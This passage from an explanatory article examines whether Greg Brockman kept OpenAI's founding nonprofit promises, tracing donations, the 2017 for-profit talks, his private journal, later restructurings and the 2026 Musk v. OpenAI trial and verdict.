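The fifth article is stricter than anything in the announcement. It makes OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and no part of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI closes, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to the government.

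The promise of openness is about as weak here as in the announcement, since "seek to" and "when applicable" give OpenAI a lot of discretion. The rule on property is much more binding, but it covers only what the nonprofit owns. Ebrahim points out that a nonprofit may own a business whose outside investors take a share of the profits.

Altman's safety rule is harder to find, since no heading in the bylaws filed with the certificate refers to releasing dangerous technology. The form also lists the nonprofit's directors in August 2017 as Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, with Levy as secretary and treasurer. Brockman and Sutskever, who had signed the public promises, were not among the directors responsible for keeping them.

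### The billion dollars

Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the announcement that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the donors' $1 billion in the next few years. Brockman and Altman had originally planned to raise $100 million, as OpenAI disclosed in March 2024. When Brockman sent Musk the draft on 22 November, Musk wanted "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

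Musk therefore chose the $1 billion figure for how it would sound, then backed it with an emailed promise of his own. It is unclear how much the other donors had pledged by 11 December, but much of the total probably depended on his promise. Readers could not have known this, and Higginbotham even reported that several technology giants had joined to "invest" the money.

By March 2024, according to OpenAI, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was more than Brockman and Altman had first hoped for but about a seventh of what they announced. Musk claimed in 2023 that he had given $100 million. At the trial, his lawyer put the figure at $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

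OpenAI's side pressed Musk in court on why he had not given the $1 billion. The launch announcement attributed that sum to all the donors together, and Musk's promise to cover the rest was private. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* wrongly describes the announcement as attributing a commitment of up to $1 billion to him. Musk testified that he made quarterly donations and paid the rent on an office building until he "lost confidence" in OpenAI's leaders. His email had no timetable or conditions, so it is hard to say when he broke his promise, but he didn't come close to covering the rest.

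Brockman didn't keep his own, much smaller promise either. In 2015 he wrote to Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, asking for a donation. He named Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Peter Thiel as donors, and said that Altman was giving $10 million and that he himself would give $100,000. Sherwood News (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the email in court in May 2026. "I did not end up donating, that's true," Brockman testified, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*.

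Altman probably provided his $10 million as a loan, though he may have turned it into a gift later. The Himalayan Times, which carried more of the Associated Press story, reported that OpenAI's application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from him.

The announcement lists "Greg" among the people who "are donating to support OpenAI", and the "About" page from around 2017 still lists him as a sponsor. His $100,000 would have made almost no difference to a laboratory with a billion dollars pledged, and he was already working there full time, but he had used the pledge to ask someone else for money.

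## Did Brockman remain committed to the nonprofit?

Brockman's commitment to a pure nonprofit lasted about a year and a half. In July 2017 he told Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit company the following year. Brockman argues that the mission stayed the same while the structure changed. Musk's lawyers told a jury that Brockman wanted to get rich. Brockman's writing from 2017 gives some support to both claims.

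### The cost of Dota

The change began with the Dota 2 project. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that each Dota experiment used more than a thousand processor cores, and that adding more kept improving the results. Those experiments used a simplified one-on-one version of the game. The full five-on-five game would require experiments at least ten times larger.

Sutskever explained in the same update, which OpenAI later published, why this was a problem for a small laboratory. A big computer cluster used to let Google run more experiments than a university could, but not bigger ones, and he didn't think that was a great advantage. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. Sixteen months earlier, he had told Musk that clusters mattered less than ideas.

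In July he estimated that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000. That would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, so a year of his donations could have covered it. But Sutskever expected spending to grow exponentially, and he estimated that reaching AGI would take "less than $10B in hardware".

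Donations on that scale were hard to imagine, but perhaps not impossible. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a year, according to KTVU. Stanford is an old university with many rich graduates, so the comparison is a bit generous. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. That supports the founders' conclusion, but Brockman had reached it six months earlier.

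### Three stages

On 13 July 2017 Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, about a meeting with Musk that day. Musk had said that a nonprofit was right early on but might not be right now. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which he didn't list. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and suggested it was another reason to change course. "100% agreed," Brockman replied, and he set out a path:

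1. An AI research nonprofit, through the end of 2017.
2. A for-profit doing AI research and hardware, starting in 2018.
3. A government project, with question marks for the date.

Brockman planned to keep the nonprofit for about five more months. The third stage, a government takeover, doesn't fit well with a plan simply to get rich, since it would probably have limited what shareholders could earn. But that stage had no date, so it didn't commit anyone to much.

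On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best one-on-one Dota players. That night Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and the founders began negotiating over who would own and run the new company.

### Equity and control

Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each themselves, according to Local News Matters. Undiluted, an 11% stake would be worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares and the job of chief executive. He also wanted to appoint enough directors to "unequivocally have initial control", which he said would change quickly.

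They nearly agreed, but on 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They offered to give up equity and personal control if that let them keep working with him, but they did not ask to keep the nonprofit.

Brockman and Sutskever also admitted to Musk that they had "allowed the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" to drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pushed harder on control. This is the best evidence that money affected Brockman's judgement in 2017, because they volunteered it at the time.

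Musk replied nine minutes later that they could do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Brockman then told Zilis he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), the ruling that later sent the case to trial.

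### The journal

Brockman was also keeping a private journal. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of it through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. Nobody had known the journal existed until the lawyers revealed it in January 2026, according to WSJ's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. In these entries, "b-corp" means a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also commits itself to a public purpose.

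| Date | Brockman's words | Context |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | Negotiating with Musk |
| 6 November 2017 | "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | After breakfast with Sutskever |
| 6 November 2017 | "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Deciding whether to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit |
| 6 November 2017 | "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | Imagining a fight over a later conversion |
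| 6 November 2017 | "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | After a meeting with Musk about fundraising |
| Days later | "it would be nice to be making the billions" | Under the heading "our plan" |

The dates come from the ruling. KTVU and Local News Matters date the $1 billion entry to August, but the founders were discussing a for-profit in both months.

Musk's lawyers argued that Brockman was secretly planning a for-profit while reassuring Musk. OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to OpenAI, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff, but they never accepted and told him only that they would try to raise money within the nonprofit.

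OpenAI's reading of the entry about a lie is the better one. Just before it, Brockman wrote "don't wanna say that we're committed", so he was deciding not to make a promise he might break. The entry about honesty is harder for OpenAI to defend. In it, Brockman predicted what Musk would say if they converted later, and he thought Musk would be right. OpenAI says that the two men's preference for a for-profit "was not a secret". But Brockman was worried about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him", and there would have been nothing to be dishonest about if Musk had known that too.

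*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports Brockman's testimony that the line about stealing the nonprofit concerned whether to push Musk off the board. Lopatto reported from the courtroom that he and Sutskever decided against it because it felt wrong personally, although it felt right for the mission. This explanation is only partial, because the next words in the entry are "to convert to a b-corp without him", which Brockman called "pretty morally bankrupt".

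He said the $1 billion was an outcome that would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He described these reflections as an attempt to work out whether he would be satisfied with his work life. Reading the journal aloud was "very painful", he said, but he was not ashamed of any of it (Belanger, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies in Musk lawsuit*). People sometimes write things in a journal to find out whether they believe them, so it would be unfair to treat every line as a settled intention. But his preference for a for-profit was more than a passing thought, because he had already told Musk about it in July. In November he ranked his options, with a suitably controlled b-corp first, a nonprofit with "lots of funding" second, and quitting third.

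### What this can show about 2015

The journal is much weaker evidence about the founding. Brockman wrote these entries almost two years after the launch, when he had new information about the cost of computing and a new quarrel with Musk. He could easily have been sincere in 2015, when the founders still expected research to be cheap, and changed his mind later. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to read out any entry from 2015 that treated the nonprofit as a ruse, but they relied on entries from 2017. That counts in Brockman's favour if the pages they received went back to 2015.

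The 2017 evidence suggests Brockman valued the nonprofit mainly as a means. In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He had made a similar argument for neutrality in November 2015. In the same January email he mentioned that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure, so Musk had some warning. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February.

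### From OpenAI LP to a $30 billion stake

Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI LP in March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). Brockman now chaired the nonprofit's board, so he was responsible for its assets in a way he hadn't been in 2015. The new company capped returns for both investors and employees, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

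According to FindLaw, the cap allowed investors and staff to take more than $250 billion in total before the nonprofit received the remainder. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit. This transfer is probably the strongest reason to think OpenAI broke a promise, because the 2015 certificate had irrevocably dedicated the nonprofit's property to charity.

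Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had wondered a year earlier, when Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft still invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement with a public benefit corporation, which has no cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and owns shares in it. OpenAI valued the shares at about $130 billion in January 2026, and in May Brockman put them at up to $200 billion. The Foundation does better under this arrangement if OpenAI is very successful but its profits don't go far beyond the old caps, because it no longer has to wait for others to reach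 their caps. It does worse if AGI brings in profits far beyond those caps, and Brockman and Sutskever said in 2019 that they expected such profits.

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money to get it. OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion, Newsday reported, so he held about 3.5% of the company, much less than the 11% he had proposed in 2017. His stake was still worth nearly thirty times the $1 billion mentioned in his journal. Molo asked whether he had given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit, and he eventually conceded that he had not.

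### Both cases in court

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial on 15 January 2026 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI bid to block trial on Musk's fraud claims denied*). OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, which a judge can give only when there is no real dispute about the important facts. She quoted the journal at length, but she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. Her ruling therefore meant that a jury might reasonably believe Musk, and she did not decide whether he was right. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor like Musk had no standing to enforce a charity's purpose.

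Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki. He still claimed that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

Molo told the jury that Musk had never opposed a for-profit subsidiary that supported the nonprofit. Musk's complaint, Molo said, was that Altman and Brockman had instead used the charity's resources to make staff and Microsoft rich. Molo compared OpenAI with a university endowment, whose managers could earn more at a hedge fund but stay partly to serve the mission. Musk testified that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 hadn't breached the trust, and that the founders had "looted" the nonprofit only by 2023. By that standard, Brockman's wish for a for-profit arm in 2017 was not in itself a betrayal.

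OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman whether he had ever committed to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman said no, and that he had never seen anyone else at OpenAI do so or heard Musk attach conditions to a donation. Taken literally, his answer fits the emails, because neither "like to continue" nor "try our best" is a promise. But Brockman sent the first of these assurances just after Musk had demanded a firm commitment, and Musk could easily have thought he was getting one.

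The defence also called Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, who testified that for-profit affiliates are "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits. His testimony helps show that the structure was not unusual, but it doesn't address Molo's complaint about who ended up with the money.

Brockman repeated his broader defence to Stratechery in September 2026. OpenAI had "innovated so much on corporate structure" around its mission, he said, and "that mission is invariant". He had drawn this distinction before the trial, when he and Sutskever wrote in 2019 that the structure might change while they remained committed to the mission "legally and personally". But in 2015 they had said that both the structure and the goal were right, and OpenAI has since dropped the words about financial return from its mission statement. The remaining aim of benefiting everyone is broad enough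 to fit almost any structure.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had filed the case in August 2024, and his claims had time limits of two to three years. OpenAI argued that he had known about the for-profit plans long before. Altman had sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk testified that he had waited because suspecting a theft is different from seeing one happen.

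The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form that the jurors answered only questions about timing. They didn't decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Brockman had broken it, or whether he deserved his stake. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The verdict doesn't support that claim, because jurors can find a complaint late without deciding whether it is true. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* rightly complained that the trial had left the questions about donors' intentions unanswered.

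Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Ninth Circuit seems not to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. On a page about Musk's lawsuits, OpenAI says "the court has affirmed" the verdict, but this probably refers to Gonzalez Rogers adopting it. A separate case, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market, is due for trial in Texas in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).
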